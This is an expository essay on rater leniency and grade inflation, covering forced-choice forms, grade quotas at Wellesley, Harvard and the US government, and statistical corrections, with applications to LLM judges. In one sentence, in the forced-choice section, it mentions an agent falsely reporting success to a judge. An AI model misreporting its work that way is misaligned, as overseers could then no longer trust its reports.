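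In the straight-line model, a lenient rater's offset raises their impression of every employee, including the average one, by the same amount, so each employee's distance from the average stays the same. But the form doesn't stop a manager from rating a whole team above 50. If the comparison group is the team itself, those ratings are contradictory, because a whole team can't be above its own average. If the group is "managers in general", nobody can tell from the ratings alone whether the team is good or the manager is generous.

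The evidence that relative scales improve the ordering is fairly consistent. In *Taking Advantage of Social Comparisons in Performance Appraisal*, Goffin, Johnston and colleagues (2009) studied 170 managers whose performance was also measured separately at an assessment centre. Adding ratings from the Relative Percentile Method to absolute ratings improved the prediction of the assessment-centre measures. Gorman cites two earlier studies in which a relative format outperformed an absolute one, on validity in 1996 and on accuracy in 1997. Goffin is an author of all three studies, so results from unconnected researchers would strengthen the evidence. *Is It All Relative?* draws on a wider range of research, in social and personality psychology as well as appraisal, and concludes that comparative ratings have generally been more valid, although researchers in these fields rely almost entirely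 on absolute ones.

One reason may be that a relative scale makes people think for longer. Carver, Goffin and Factor (2019), in *Relative and Absolute Self-Ratings of Work Performance*, asked people how they had rated their own work. For relative ratings, people described two steps, evaluating their performance and then comparing it with a reference group. For absolute ratings, they described only one step, in which they considered less. These accounts may not match what people did, and the study presents the difference only as a possible explanation.

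Employees may not welcome a switch to relative ratings. According to Gorman, a 2007 study found that people saw absolute formats as fairer. That is understandable, since an employee's relative rating can fall because a colleague improved.

### The influence of the other items

All of these formats share a weakness. An item's result depends on what the grader compares it with. The effect is easiest to see in the credit that Yu's method assigns within a group. Without ties, it is the number of items beaten minus the number lost to, divided by K − 1. Answer B, with a quality of 7, would earn the following in three different groups if the judge made no mistakes:

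| Qualities of the other answers | B's rank | B's credit |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 6 and 3 | 2nd | +0.33 |
| 9, 8.5 and 8 | 4th | −1 |
| 5, 4 and 3 | 1st | +1 |

A judge can order every group perfectly and still give the same answer the highest possible credit in one group and the lowest in another. Highland and Berkshire (1951), in *A Methodological Study of Forced-Choice Performance Rating*, warn of the same problem in performance appraisal. When supervisors rank many small groups, the same rank can stand for very different abilities. Gertzen (1976), in *Diagnostic Forced-Choice Evaluation of Police Officers*, adds that the officer at the top of a ranking may still be below standard. A ranking alone therefore can't determine who passes a fixed threshold.

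The other items in a group can also change the grader's impression of an item, which affects the judgment itself and not only the arithmetic. *When good = better than average* points out that a woman who is 5 feet 9 inches tall is more likely to call herself tall than a man of the same height, because people apply the word relative to a group they have in mind. Absolute scales therefore involve comparison too. Two managers who both write "good" may be thinking of different groups, and the form doesn't record which, whereas a relative scale at least specifies the group.

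Designers can limit both effects by controlling which items appear together. If each item appears in several randomly chosen sets, as in best-worst scaling, the effects of stronger and weaker items around it tend to average out. If every set contains an item of known quality, results from different sets become comparable. A developer can check an LLM judge for the second effect by having it rank the same two answers alongside different sets of other answers. If their order reverses more often than it does when the judge repeats the same ranking, the other answers are affecting the judgment.

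### How a forced-choice form hides the generous answer

A forced-choice form has a built-in standard, so its ratings don't depend on comparisons with other people. The format came out of the US Army's research on rating officers during the Second World War.

To build one, a designer collects statements that people use to describe good and bad workers, and measures two things about each. One is how attractive it sounds. The other is how well it separates good workers from weak ones, which requires a group of workers whose quality the designer already knows from another source. The designer then groups statements that sound equally attractive but differ in how well they separate the workers. Here is an invented block, from which the rater must pick the two statements that fit the employee best:

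| Statement | Attractiveness (1–5) | Chosen for strong employees | Chosen for weak employees | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots problems before they cause delays | 4.2 | 70% | 41% | 1 |
| Finishes difficult jobs | 4.1 | 62% | 39% | 1 |
| Gets on well with everyone | 4.2 | 36% | 61% | 0 |
| Is always willing to help | 4.1 | 32% | 59% | 0 |

The rater never sees the last four columns. All the statements are compliments, so feeling generous towards the employee gives the rater no reason to prefer one over another. In the straight-line model, the offset raises all four by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice.

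Suppose a form has 20 such blocks, for a maximum of 40 points. Honest raters would give a strong employee about 26 points on average and a weak one 16. A manager who wants to protect the weak employee but can't guess the key might pick at random, which yields about 20. On an ordinary scale, the same manager could award all 40. The form limits inflation but doesn't remove it. Gertzen notes that raters may describe an obviously effective colleague instead of the person they are rating, which in this example would give the weak employee about 26.

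### Evidence from the armed forces

The US Army Personnel Research Section's *Comparison of the Rating Check List (RCL) and Forced Choice List (FCL)* (1945) compared a forced-choice form with a checklist of the same content. Each block of five words combined a desirable pair, an undesirable pair and a neutral word. A typical block was "attentive", "easily confused", "listless", "responsible" and "sincere". One group of raters used the checklist, marking how far each word applied to the officer on a five-point scale. A second group used the forced-choice form, picking the most and the least descriptive word in each block. A third group did both.

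The researchers measured validity as the correlation with ratings by the officers' associates. It was 0.466 for forced choice (111 officers) and 0.345 for the checklist (123 officers), even though the checklist had almost twice as many scored items. With groups this small, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance, and the groups also had different officers and raters. On the combined form, the checklist's validity rose above 0.5, about equal to or higher than that of the forced choices on the same form. The Personnel Research Section suggests that raters considered each word more seriously when they knew they would have to choose. Raters also complained about the time it took and felt they were answering the same questions repeatedly.

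Highland and Berkshire later compared six kinds of forced-choice form for rating Air Force instructors. They tested validity, reliability, how much raters liked each form, and how far raters could raise the scores when told to make them as high as possible. The best designs overall used blocks of four favourable statements, from which the rater picked either the two most descriptive or the most and the least descriptive. The two forms that mixed favourable and unfavourable statements in a block, as the Army's did, performed worse. They had the highest reliabilities (0.96 and 0.97) but the lowest validities (0.53 and 0.56), so consistent scores were again not necessarily accurate.

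Later research has also tended to favour forced choice. Gorman cites a 2007 study that used multinational samples from 29 studies and found forced-choice forms more valid than ordinary agree-or-disagree scales. King found that a forced-choice scale reduced halo in a large state police agency. But in *Validity of Ratings as Related to Rating Techniques and Conditions* (1954), Bayroff, Haggerty and Rundquist tested graphic scales and a modified forced-choice form on about 400 Army officers, and concluded that averaging ratings was a more effective way to raise validity than using forced choice.

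Most of this evidence concerns ordering, although the designers mainly wanted to stop inflation. Highland and Berkshire found little evidence on inflation in 1951. Several of the favourable early results came from experiments in which raters had no reason to be lenient. A proper test compares ratings that count with ratings that don't. Jawahar and Williams made this comparison when they pooled studies to test Taylor and Wherry's 1951 prediction.

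### Why raters disliked it

Raters resented forced-choice forms because the forms kept them from knowing how high or low they were rating someone, which is also why designers liked them. Highland and Berkshire suggest that raters use leniency to avoid an unpleasant responsibility, and that they resent a form that prevents this. Raters also objected to choosing between two insulting descriptions of a fellow officer. Removing the negative statements solves that problem, but Gertzen reports that some raters then want a direct way to say that a person is unqualified.

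Some of these raters worked against the form. Gertzen describes how they might record their choices and compare them with the final scores, if they receive those back, to work out the key. The Army kept its scoring keys secret, but a supervisor who doesn't know what produced a score can't use it to advise an employee. Highland and Berkshire propose attaching a separate sheet on which the rater lists the person's strengths and weaknesses.

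An LLM judge wouldn't object to a forced-choice form, but it would need its own version. The statements would have to sound equally favorable to the model, which may judge them differently than people do, and the developer would need answers of known quality to work out which statements distinguish good answers from bad ones. The form might also help less than it does with managers, because forced choice works best when a rater knows the truth and wants to hide it. A judge that accepts an agent's false report of success will probably pick the wrong statements even when it is trying to be accurate.

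## Quotas and forced distributions

A quota, or forced distribution, limits how often a rater may use each grade. Unlike a forced-choice form, which limits inflation by hiding which answer is the generous one, it lets the rater see which grades are generous. If only two employees in ten may receive the top grade, a lenient manager can still choose who gets it but can't give it to everyone.

A quota necessarily removes inflation if it matches the share of items that deserve each grade. It has therefore worked only if more items get the right grade, and a lower average doesn't show that.

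### Caps, full distributions and pools

The mildest quota is a cap, which limits only the share of top grades. Kupor (2025), in *Issuance of Regulations on Assuring Responsive and Accountable Federal Executive Management*, announced a cap for career senior executives in the US government. Agencies with at least five such executives may place no more than 30% of them in the two highest levels, unless the president grants a waiver.

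A full distribution sets a share for every grade, including the low ones. In *The Complementary Use of Experiments and Field Data to Evaluate Management Practices*, Kampkötter and Sliwka (2015) give the best-known example, General Electric, whose managers had to name the top 20% and the bottom 10% of their employees each year. A manager with a uniformly good team has to withhold some top grades under a cap, and under a full distribution also has to give someone a poor grade.

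Some companies recommend a distribution instead of requiring one. One multinational firm suggested that about 60% of employees get the middle of five grades, at most 30% get one of the top two and at most 10% get one of the bottom two. In practice, more than 65% got the middle grade and more than 30% got the second-best, while fewer than 5% got the second-worst and almost nobody got the worst. Managers roughly followed the guideline for the top grades, where a bonus budget also limited them, but they were still reluctant to give bad grades.

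A company can apply a quota to each manager's team separately, or pool several teams and let their managers settle the grades together in a panel. Kampkötter and Sliwka report that such panels often discuss 60 or 80 employees at once.

### Why small groups get wrong grades

Suppose that 20% of all items deserve the top grade, and that every group of ten must receive exactly two. Even a grader who orders each group perfectly will make mistakes, because the good items aren't spread evenly. If items end up in groups at random, the chance that a group contains exactly two deserving items is

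45 × 0.2² × 0.8⁸ = 0.30

where 45 is the number of ways to choose two items from ten. So the quota fits only 30% of groups. Another 38% contain fewer than two deserving items, and the grader has to promote something. The remaining 32% contain more than two, and something good misses out.

A group with *k* deserving items gets |*k* − 2| wrong grades, which averages 0.97 per group, or about one item in ten. Half of these errors are undeserved top grades. The rest are deserved top grades that weren't given, and they affect about a quarter of the items that deserve one.

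| Group size | Top grades required | Groups that fit the quota | Items graded wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 41% | 15.5% |
| 10 | 2 | 30% | 9.7% |
| 20 | 4 | 22% | 7.0% |
| 60 | 12 | 13% | 4.1% |
| 100 | 20 | 10% | 3.2% |

Groups of four do worse than groups of ten, although the quota is exactly right for more of them, because one mistake affects a quarter of the group. In 41% of groups of four, no item deserves the top grade but one gets it anyway. Rounding the quota up from 0.8 items to 1 explains little of the error. If 25% of items deserved the top grade, so that a quota of one in four matched the overall rate, the error would still be 15.8%. The error in small groups matters for language models because developers often have a model write a handful of answers to each prompt and grade them as a group.

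Real groups also differ by more than chance. Suppose 35% of answers deserve the top grade on the easy half of the prompts, and only 5% do on the hard half. The overall share is still 20%, but the error rises to 20% for groups of four and 16% for groups of ten. It stays at about 15% even for groups of a hundred, because larger groups reduce chance variation but not the difference between easy and hard prompts.

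A single quota for all the answers would avoid both problems. But someone then has to compare items from different groups, and if different raters graded them, the lenient raters' items will take most of the top grades. Managers address this by meeting in panels to discuss their standards. The US Office of Personnel Management's *Performance Management Officer Manual*, written for federal agencies, recommends a single agency-wide distribution for small agencies, and several levels with central oversight for large ones.

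Whether a quota helps despite these errors depends on how lenient the rater was before. A rater who orders items perfectly but gives 60% of them the top grade, when only 20% deserve it, gets 40% of the grades wrong. A quota of two top grades in every ten items cuts that to about 10%. If the same rater gives the top grade to only 25%, the error is 5% without the quota and roughly double that with it. The quota reduces errors only if the rater would otherwise give the top grade to more than about 30% of items. A quota also can't correct poor ordering. Someone who picks two of every ten items at random still gets 32% of the grades wrong.

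A cap on top grades lets an honest rater avoid half of the errors an exact quota causes, because the rater doesn't have to give top grades to a group with no excellent work. In groups of ten, the error falls from 9.7% to 4.8%. A lenient rater will give as many top grades as the cap allows, so the cap then works like an exact quota.

### Effects on effort and cooperation

People respond to how others grade them, so a quota may change the work as well as the grades. Berger, Harbring and Sliwka (2013) tested this in a laboratory in *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution*. They formed fixed groups of one "supervisor" and three "workers" of similar ability, and the workers did a tedious task for eight rounds. After each round, the supervisor saw how much each worker had produced and graded everyone from 1 (best) to 5. A 1 earned a bonus of €10 and a 5 earned nothing, but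 only one randomly chosen round was paid out. The supervisor earned more when the workers produced more, and in the main version didn't pay for the bonuses.

Supervisors who could grade freely gave more than 80% of workers a 1 or a 2. Under the quota, supervisors had to give one worker a 1 or 2, one a 3 and one a 4 or 5. Most still chose the more generous grade when they had a choice, giving a 1 rather than a 2 and a 4 rather than a 5.

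Output was about 6% higher with the quota, and 12% higher in a version where supervisors shared the cost of the bonuses. Without a quota, workers seem to have noticed that they got good bonuses anyway and put in less effort. The 2010 version of *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution* reports that output also rose after supervisors chose to differentiate between workers. Supervisors who are willing to give different grades may therefore get some of the benefit without a quota.

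The effect was less clear when participants had already worked without the quota. Most employers who introduce a quota would be in this position, since their employees are used to generous grades.

In another version, workers could anonymously block a colleague's screen for 20 seconds, but doing so also blocked their own for 3 seconds. Here the quota lowered output, because slowing a rival down is as useful as working faster when only one person can get the top grade.

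These results are about motivation. The supervisors knew exactly how much everyone had produced, so the experiment couldn't test whether a quota helps people judge work that is hard to measure. Because the workers had similar ability, the quota probably often attached large differences in pay to small differences in output.

Loberg, Nüesch and Foege (2021), in *Forced distribution rating systems and team collaboration*, studied ordinary teamwork, in which employees had no explicit option to sabotage each other. They ran three experiments, each with 20 teams of three employees and a supervisor. In every round, the supervisor divided a fixed bonus pool, either freely or by giving two thirds to one employee, one third to another and nothing to the last. Because the pool was the same size either way, supervisors couldn't be lenient on average, and the quota changed only how unequal the bonuses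 were.

| Task | Result measured | Free division | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting cards alone | Time needed | 314 seconds | 274 seconds |
| Sorting cards as a team | Time needed | 395 seconds | 472 seconds |
| Answering questions with shared information | Average error | 8.1% | 20.6% |

The quota made people about 13% faster when they worked alone and 19% slower when they worked together. In the third experiment, each employee held one piece of information that the others lacked, so employees could slow each other down just by keeping quiet. When the task was to work out Brazil's population, for example, one employee knew how it compared with Egypt's, another how Egypt's compared with Spain's, and the third how Spain's compared with Germany's. They could exchange these facts in a chatroom that the supervisor couldn't see. Under the quota, they made an average of 5.2 task-relevant statements,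 compared with 8.2 without it. Small talk also fell, but that drop was not significant in the stricter statistical test.

The teams also rated the quota as less fair than free division, but people working alone did not rate it significantly less fair. The teams had some reason to object, because the supervisor in the team card task could watch but had no separate measure of each person's contribution. Supervisors who could choose made 58% of the bonuses exactly equal. Equal bonuses may have been the most accurate ones available, but the quota forced large differences in pay.

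The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each experiment had only 20 teams, and students who meet for two hours have no lasting relationships to protect. By contrast, in a survey of German employees that Kampkötter and Sliwka analysed, those in firms with a recommended distribution reported more mutual help and fairer pay, and no lower job satisfaction. But recommendations are weaker than quotas, and Kampkötter and Sliwka think well-managed firms are simply more likely to recommend a distribution.

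### Capped grades at Wellesley, Harvard and the US government

Colleges have used grade caps long enough to show their effects outside the laboratory. In fall 2004, Wellesley College capped the average grade at 3.33, or B+, in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students. A cap on the average is more flexible than a cap on A's, since a class of ten could meet it with ten B+ grades or with six A's and four C+ grades. Professors could also request an exception for an unusually good class.

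Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2014), in *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College*, compared departments that had to lower their grades, mostly in the humanities and social sciences, with those already under the cap, mostly in the sciences and economics. Grades in the first group fell by 0.17 points, about a sixth of a letter grade, relative to the second. The share of straight A's (previously about 29%) fell by 14 percentage points, the share of grades in the B range rose by 17 percentage points, and the share of grades of C− or lower hardly changed. Professors had moved students from the A range to the B range, with no sign that they gave a few students very low grades to save A's for the rest.

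Butcher and colleagues had no independent measure of the coursework, so they couldn't test directly whether the new grades were more accurate. Grades fell by about 0.3 points, much more than average, for students who had entered with the lowest scores on verbal and quantitative tests. This is indirect evidence of greater accuracy, since one would expect such a drop if generous grading had hidden real differences. Grades also fell by 0.36 points for Black students. Butcher and colleagues note that such gaps could also arise if more pressure over grades harmed some students' work, and their data can't rule this out.

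In the departments that complied with the cap, enrolment in the affected courses fell by nearly 19% relative to other departments, and the number of majors fell by about 30%. Students also rated their professors lower, and the share of "do not recommend" ratings rose from about 5% to just over 7%. These reactions help explain why professors inflate grades and why one department can't easily stop on its own.

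Starting in spring 2006, average grades in the affected departments rose slightly above the cap. According to Wellesley College's *Grading Policy*, the college ended the cap in fall 2019 and now requires each department to discuss its grading every year.

In May 2026, Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences (FAS) voted 458 to 201 to limit A's in each course to 20% of the students plus four, starting in fall 2027. Harvard FAS's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes* reports that A's had reached two thirds of all letter grades, and that supporters expect the cap to reduce that share to about one third.

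The extra four A's largely solve the small-group problem. A professor may give six A's in a seminar of ten, so if 20% of students deserve an A, the cap would deny one to a deserving student in fewer than one such seminar in a thousand. But a lenient professor can still give three times as many A's in that seminar as the students deserve, whereas the limit in a lecture of 150 is only 34. A− grades have no limit, so professors may end up giving them to nearly everyone else, which would shift the compression from A to A−.

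The US government long prohibited forced distributions for its employees. Bloomberg Government's *Federal HR Office Moves to Curb High Scores for Senior Staff* (2025) reports that 96% of senior executives received top ratings in 2023, before the 30% cap. *Issuance of Regulations on Performance Appraisal* (Kupor, 2026) lifted the ban for most other federal employees, effective August 6, 2026. Federal News Network's *OPM sets 40% cap on high performance ratings for federal employees* (2026) reports that the following month the personnel office limited high ratings to 40%, calling the limit "a ceiling, not a target".

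FedManager's *OPM Says New Performance Rating Rules Apply to Current Evaluation Cycle* reports that the new rules apply to the appraisal year that ended in September 2026. Employees had therefore done most of that year's work before the limit existed. *A rushed and complicated system* (Heckman, 2026) describes managers playing a numbers game and a risk of setting teammates against each other, the same danger found in the laboratory experiments. It is too early for data on how the work has changed. The size of the caps is also hard to justify from ratings alone. A figure of 96% strongly suggests inflation, but it is consistent with 30% of executives deserving a high rating, or 60%. If the true figure is 60%, the cap denies a high rating to at least half of those who earned one.

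Morrill (2026) argues in *Degrading the Grade* that universities should worry less about the average grade and more about differences between graders. In spring 2025, one instructor of an introductory economics course at North Carolina State University gave A's to 17% of a class, while another instructor of the course gave them to more than 80%. An A from the first instructor means much more than an A from the second, whatever the right average is.

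Morrill proposes penalising instructors for straying from their department's average, an idea that so far exists only as a mathematical model. Suppose that three instructors would give A's to 20%, 50% and 80% of their students, and that each cares as much about avoiding the penalty as about following their own professional standards. In the model, they would then give A's to 35%, 50% and 65%. The average stays at 50%, so the penalty doesn't reduce grade inflation, but the meaning of an A becomes more consistent across classes. Unlike a quota, this rule doesn't require anyone to know how many students deserve an A.

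### Quotas for LLM judges

All of these studies used human graders, and many of their findings depend on human motives. An LLM judge has no colleagues to protect, and the grades in a one-off evaluation can't change the answers, so neither the 6% gain in output nor the damage to teamwork carries over to ordinary grading by a model. The sampling errors do carry over, because they come from arithmetic. During training, however, a model responds to its grades, and rewards normalised within a group act as an implicit curve.

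The best argument for giving an LLM judge a quota is that its grades might then reflect distinctions it can already make. Both judges in Yu's lunar-lander test, for instance, gave many descriptions the same score but different ranks. Filling a quota is a coarser version of ranking, so a judge that ranks well can probably do it. This is still an inference from ranking, and quotas need to be tested directly.

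A developer can impose a quota in the judge's prompt, for example by asking it to give the top grade to exactly two of the ten answers shown. The judge has to see all ten together, so the order of the answers and the presence of the others can influence each grade, as they do in rankings. The judge may also miscount, so the software should check the number of top grades.

A judge that sees one answer per call can't follow a quota, because its input doesn't include the grades of the other answers. Telling it that "about 20% of answers deserve a 5" only indicates how strict to be. As with the reworded instructions in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, this may shift the scores but probably won't improve the ranking of the answers much.

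Software can also apply the quota after scoring. It sorts all the scores and assigns grades by percentile, so that the highest 20% become 5s, the next 30% become 4s, and so on. This guarantees the distribution and needs no further calls to the judge, but it can't improve the ordering because it only relabels the scores. Huang and Zhou's adjusted cut-off was a quota of this kind, so it couldn't improve the ordering either.

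Ties are a particular problem for percentile grades. The lenient rater from the first section gave B and C the same score, although only A and B deserved to pass. If exactly two must pass, A passes, but the software has to choose between B and C, and a random choice will be wrong half the time. A judge given all four answers and the quota in its prompt could compare B with C directly. Probability-weighted scores might also separate them, without extra model calls.

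A direct test would have one judge grade the same answers twice, once freely and once with a quota in the prompt. The tester would then map the free scores to the quota's percentiles. If the prompted quota gave more correct grades than the mapping, it would have improved the ordering. If the two did equally well, the mapping would be the better choice because it is simpler. The answers would need trusted grades, and some batches should contain far more or far fewer good answers than the quota assumes, since a test where the share of good answers always matched the quota would favour it.

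A quota that requires some answers to pass is risky when the grade decides whether an answer is acceptable. If all four answers to a prompt contain dangerous advice, a rule that one must pass will let one through. A cap on the number of passes allows the judge to reject all four.

### Why a quota hides improvement

A fixed share of top grades can't show whether a model is getting better or worse. Suppose that 20% of version 1's answers deserve the top grade and 50% of version 2's do. A developer who grades each version separately with a 20% quota will still give the top grade to 20% of each version's answers.

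Grading equal numbers of answers from both versions in one pool reveals the difference. With 100 answers from each version, 70 answers deserve a top grade, but the quota allows only 40. If the judge makes no mistakes and the 40 best answers come from the two versions in the same proportion as the 70 deserving ones, version 1 gets about 11 top grades and version 2 about 29.

| Method | Version 1 top grades | Version 2 top grades |
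|---|---|---|
| Correct grades | 20% | 50% |
| Separate quotas of 20% | 20% | 20% |
| One quota of 20% for both | 11% | 29% |
| Cut-off fixed on version 1 | 20% | 50% |

The pooled quota ranks the versions correctly, but version 1 seems to have gotten worse, falling from 20% to 11% although its answers are the same. Its share will change again when version 3 joins the pool, so a chart of these figures over time would be misleading.

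A better method uses the quota only once. The developer finds the score that separates the top 20% of version 1's answers from the rest and keeps it as the cut-off for later versions. Any number of version 2's answers can then get the top grade. This works only while the judge's standard stays the same. A new judge model or a reworded prompt can change that standard, so developers need to regrade some old answers whenever they change either one.

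## Correcting lenient scores after they are collected

Setting a cut-off using old answers is a kind of correction, because the judge keeps using the same scale and only the meaning of its scores changes. More thorough corrections also leave the grader's form unchanged, so they are the main alternative to changing the format. They usually cost less, since they need trusted scores for only a few items. They mostly correct where scores fall on the scale, and they improve the ranking of items only when different raters have scored different items.

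### From subtraction to a fitted line

The simplest correction uses anchor items, which already have trusted scores. The developer measures how much too high a rater scores these items on average, then subtracts that amount from all the rater's scores. A better correction fits a straight line relating the rater's anchor scores to the trusted ones, which also adjusts for a rater who spreads scores too narrowly or too widely.

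Suppose the four answers from the first section serve as anchors. The lenient rater's scores average 8 and the true qualities 6.25, so the offset is 1.75. The line that fits best is

corrected score = 6.25 + 3 × (score − 8)

| Answer | Quality | Score | Score minus 1.75 | Score from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 7.25 | 9.25 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
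| D | 3 | 7 | 5.25 | 3.25 |

After subtraction, the best answer's score is 1.75 points too low and the worst answer's is still 2.25 points too high. The line puts every score within 0.75 points of the answer's quality. With a pass mark of 7, B now wrongly fails under both corrections, and lowering the mark enough to pass B would also pass C.

A steep line also magnifies random error in a new score, so a slope of 3 triples it. Ordinary line fitting limits this by producing a flatter line when the rater is noisy, which pulls the corrected scores toward the average.

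Without anchors, an analyst has only the rater's own scores to work from. To standardise them, the analyst subtracts the rater's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation of that rater's scores. If one rater gives three papers 8, 9 and 10 and another gives three other papers 5, 6 and 7, both sets become −1, 0 and 1. This correction is right if the two batches were equally good, which is likely when batches are large and random. If the first rater received better papers, standardising erases a real difference, just as a separate quota for each group does.

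### Estimating severity and quality together

Analysts can avoid that assumption if some items have more than one rater. In this example, raters P and Q both scored essay Y:

| Essay | Rater P | Rater Q | Plain average | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | – | 8 | 8 |
| Y | 7 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Z | – | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Rater Q gave essay Y two points less than rater P did, so the correction adds two points to all of Q's scores. Essay Z then moves level with essay X and above Y. This improves the ordering only between essays scored by different raters, because adding the same amount to all of Q's scores can't change how Q ordered Y and Z.

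One shared essay is weak evidence, since Q may simply have disliked it. Many-facet Rasch measurement uses all the overlaps in a set of ratings to estimate the severity of every rater and the quality of every item together. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, give the model as

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold(k)

P(k) is the chance that the rater gives grade k, and P(k − 1) is the chance of the grade just below. Difficulty belongs to the question or criterion, and the threshold measures how hard it is to reach grade k. Suppose quality minus difficulty minus threshold equals 1. A lenient rater with a severity of −1 then chooses the higher of the two grades 88% of the time, and a strict rater with a severity of 1 does so 50% of the time. Software estimates the values that best fit all the grades. The model also accounts for lenient and strict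 raters having less room to differ at the ends of the scale.

McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, applied the model to a British examination for physicians. The 10,145 candidates each performed seven tasks, and two examiners watched each task, so the analysis could compare examiners who had seen the same performance. According to *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments*, differences in examiners' leniency accounted for 12% of the variation in that examination. In a 2008 test of communication skills, the figure was 44%, more than four times the share due to the students' ability.

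Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply the same model to human ratings of summaries in an OpenAI dataset to separate each summary's quality from its raters' severity. The model suits such labels because many people each rate a small part of the data.

The model measures each rater's severity only relative to the other raters, so it cannot detect leniency that they all share equally. An analyst who cares about where scores fall on the scale therefore still needs an outside reference. Sachdeva and Boudol used a large set of human ratings of hateful comments on social media, and placed nine language models on the same scale as the human raters. All nine labelled comments as hateful more readily than the median person.

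However, a single severity figure didn't describe each model well. The models were generally too reluctant to report dehumanising or violent content, and too ready to apply the overall label "hate speech". When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, four models became significantly stricter, and for one of them the odds of choosing the next more hateful answer fell by almost half. Severity also varied with the group that a comment attacked. These results support a criticism in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), which describes constant severity across the people or things rated as a weak assumption of the usual statistical models.

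### A corrected cut-off against a tournament

Huang and Zhou most directly compared correcting scores with changing the rating format. Besides the direct ratings and the Elo tournament described earlier, they tried three procedures on the same 232 conference papers. In Anchor Rating, the model scores one paper while seeing three similar papers from the previous year with their reviewers' scores. In Group Rating, it sees five papers at once and scores each from 1 to 10. The third procedure is a Swiss tournament, which pairs papers with similar records over eight rounds, whereas the Elo tournament draws pairs at random, about ten pairs per paper.

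| Procedure | Inflation | Rank correlation with reviewers | Scores between 6 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | +2.13 | 0.422 | 97% |
| Anchor Rating | +2.51 | 0.369 | 94% |
| Group Rating | +1.98 | 0.388 | 68% |
| Elo | +0.67 | 0.410 | 37% |
| Swiss | +0.04 | 0.080 | 28% |

Elo gives every paper the same starting rating, then moves points from the loser of each comparison to the winner. The winner gains 32 × (1 − E) points, where E is its chance of winning based on the current ratings. A paper therefore gains 16 points for beating an equally rated paper and fewer for beating a lower-rated one.

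Direct rating and Elo order the papers about equally well, but at the acceptance threshold of 6, direct rating rejects 4.3% of weak papers while Elo rejects 66.4%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.034 for direct rating and 0.267 for Elo.

Part of Elo's advantage comes from a rescaling step at the end. Huang and Zhou turned the final ratings into scores with

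score = 1 + 9 × (rating − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Low inflation after ratings are rescaled to run from 1 to 10 is not evidence of good judgment, because the lowest-rated paper always gets a 1 and the highest-rated a 10, however good or bad they are. A judge that picked the winner of each pair at random would produce ratings spread roughly evenly around the middle, with an average near 5.5, only about 0.3 above the reviewers' average of 5.16. The Swiss tournament came close to this, with almost no inflation and no significant correlation. So did Llama 3.3 70B, whose Elo scores had an inflation of 0.19 and a correlation of 0.04, although its direct scores were 3.42 points too high.

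A tournament doesn't always lower inflation either. With GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, inflation was slightly higher with Elo (+1.11) than with direct rating (+0.99), and much higher with the Swiss tournament (+3.82). The rescaling sets only the two ends of the scale, and three quarters of this model's Elo scores fell between 5.5 and 6.5.

To separate how high the scores were from how they ordered the papers, Huang and Zhou then set each cut-off to reject the same share of papers as the reviewers' scores would (the base rate). They ran three of the procedures on all 11,513 scored submissions and compared decisions on the 8,655 that were not withdrawn. Reviewers had scored 59.5% of these below 6, and matching that share moved the cut-off for direct rating to 7.67.

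| Procedure | Calls per paper | Weak papers rejected, cut-off 6 | Kappa, cut-off 6 | Weak papers rejected, matched | Kappa, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3 | 0.5% | 0.004 | 66.9% | 0.112 |
| Elo | 12.5 | 61.4% | 0.076 | 62.7% | 0.079 |
| Swiss | 7 | 80.6% | 0.061 | 62.8% | 0.078 |

Direct rating moves from last place to first, with a small but statistically significant lead, and uses about a quarter as many calls as Elo. In a further test on the 232 papers, both procedures had five calls per paper. The average of five direct scores correlated with the reviewers' scores at 0.482, against 0.410 for Elo, and also had a higher kappa at matched cut-offs (0.296 against 0.225). With the cut-off left at 6, averaging did not help, because the average of scores that are too high is also too high.

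However, the methods being compared are weak. Corrected direct rating agreed with the reviewers' verdicts on 57.7% of papers, less than the 59.5% that rejecting every paper would have achieved. A single human reviewer's agreement with the others had a kappa of 0.341.

Anchor Rating inflated scores the most of the five procedures, so showing anchors to a judge is no substitute for using them to correct its scores. The model gave a 7 to one paper that all three reviewers had scored 1, even though the example papers averaged 3.7. Huang and Zhou blame their choice of examples. They used only papers on which all reviewers agreed, and those scores clustered near the middle of the scale and never exceeded 8. A fitted correction would have had the model score the examples too, which would have measured its error directly.

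Group Rating did better when the test was correlation with later citations. For 126 of the papers, that correlation was 0.568 for the reviewers' scores, 0.380 for Group Rating, 0.308 for Elo and 0.238 for direct rating. After controlling for the reviewers' scores, the correlations fell to 0.304 for Group Rating, 0.140 for Elo and 0.090 for direct rating. Scoring five papers together may therefore capture something about a paper's influence that reviewers' scores miss. But the Group Rating figures average three runs and the others use one, which makes its scores less noisy. Group Rating also favoured papers that came early in the prompt. The test would be worth repeating with equal numbers of runs and with papers from other conferences.

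### How many anchor essays a judge needs

Anchors require correct scores for individual items, which matching a base rate does not. People have to supply those scores, so the number of anchors matters. Sunkavalli tested this on the 977 Brazilian essays, where the twelve judges ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it. Trained people differ much less than the judges do. On four sets of English essays, two trained raters differed by about 1% of the scale, while the judges differed by 15% to 33%.

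The table shows the judges' typical error (root mean square) on essays that played no part in the correction.

| Correction | Anchor essays | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Subtract the offset | 10 | 167 |
| Subtract the offset | 30 | 162 |
| Subtract the offset | 100 | 160 |
| Straight line | 100 | 154 |
| Match percentiles | 100 | 178 |

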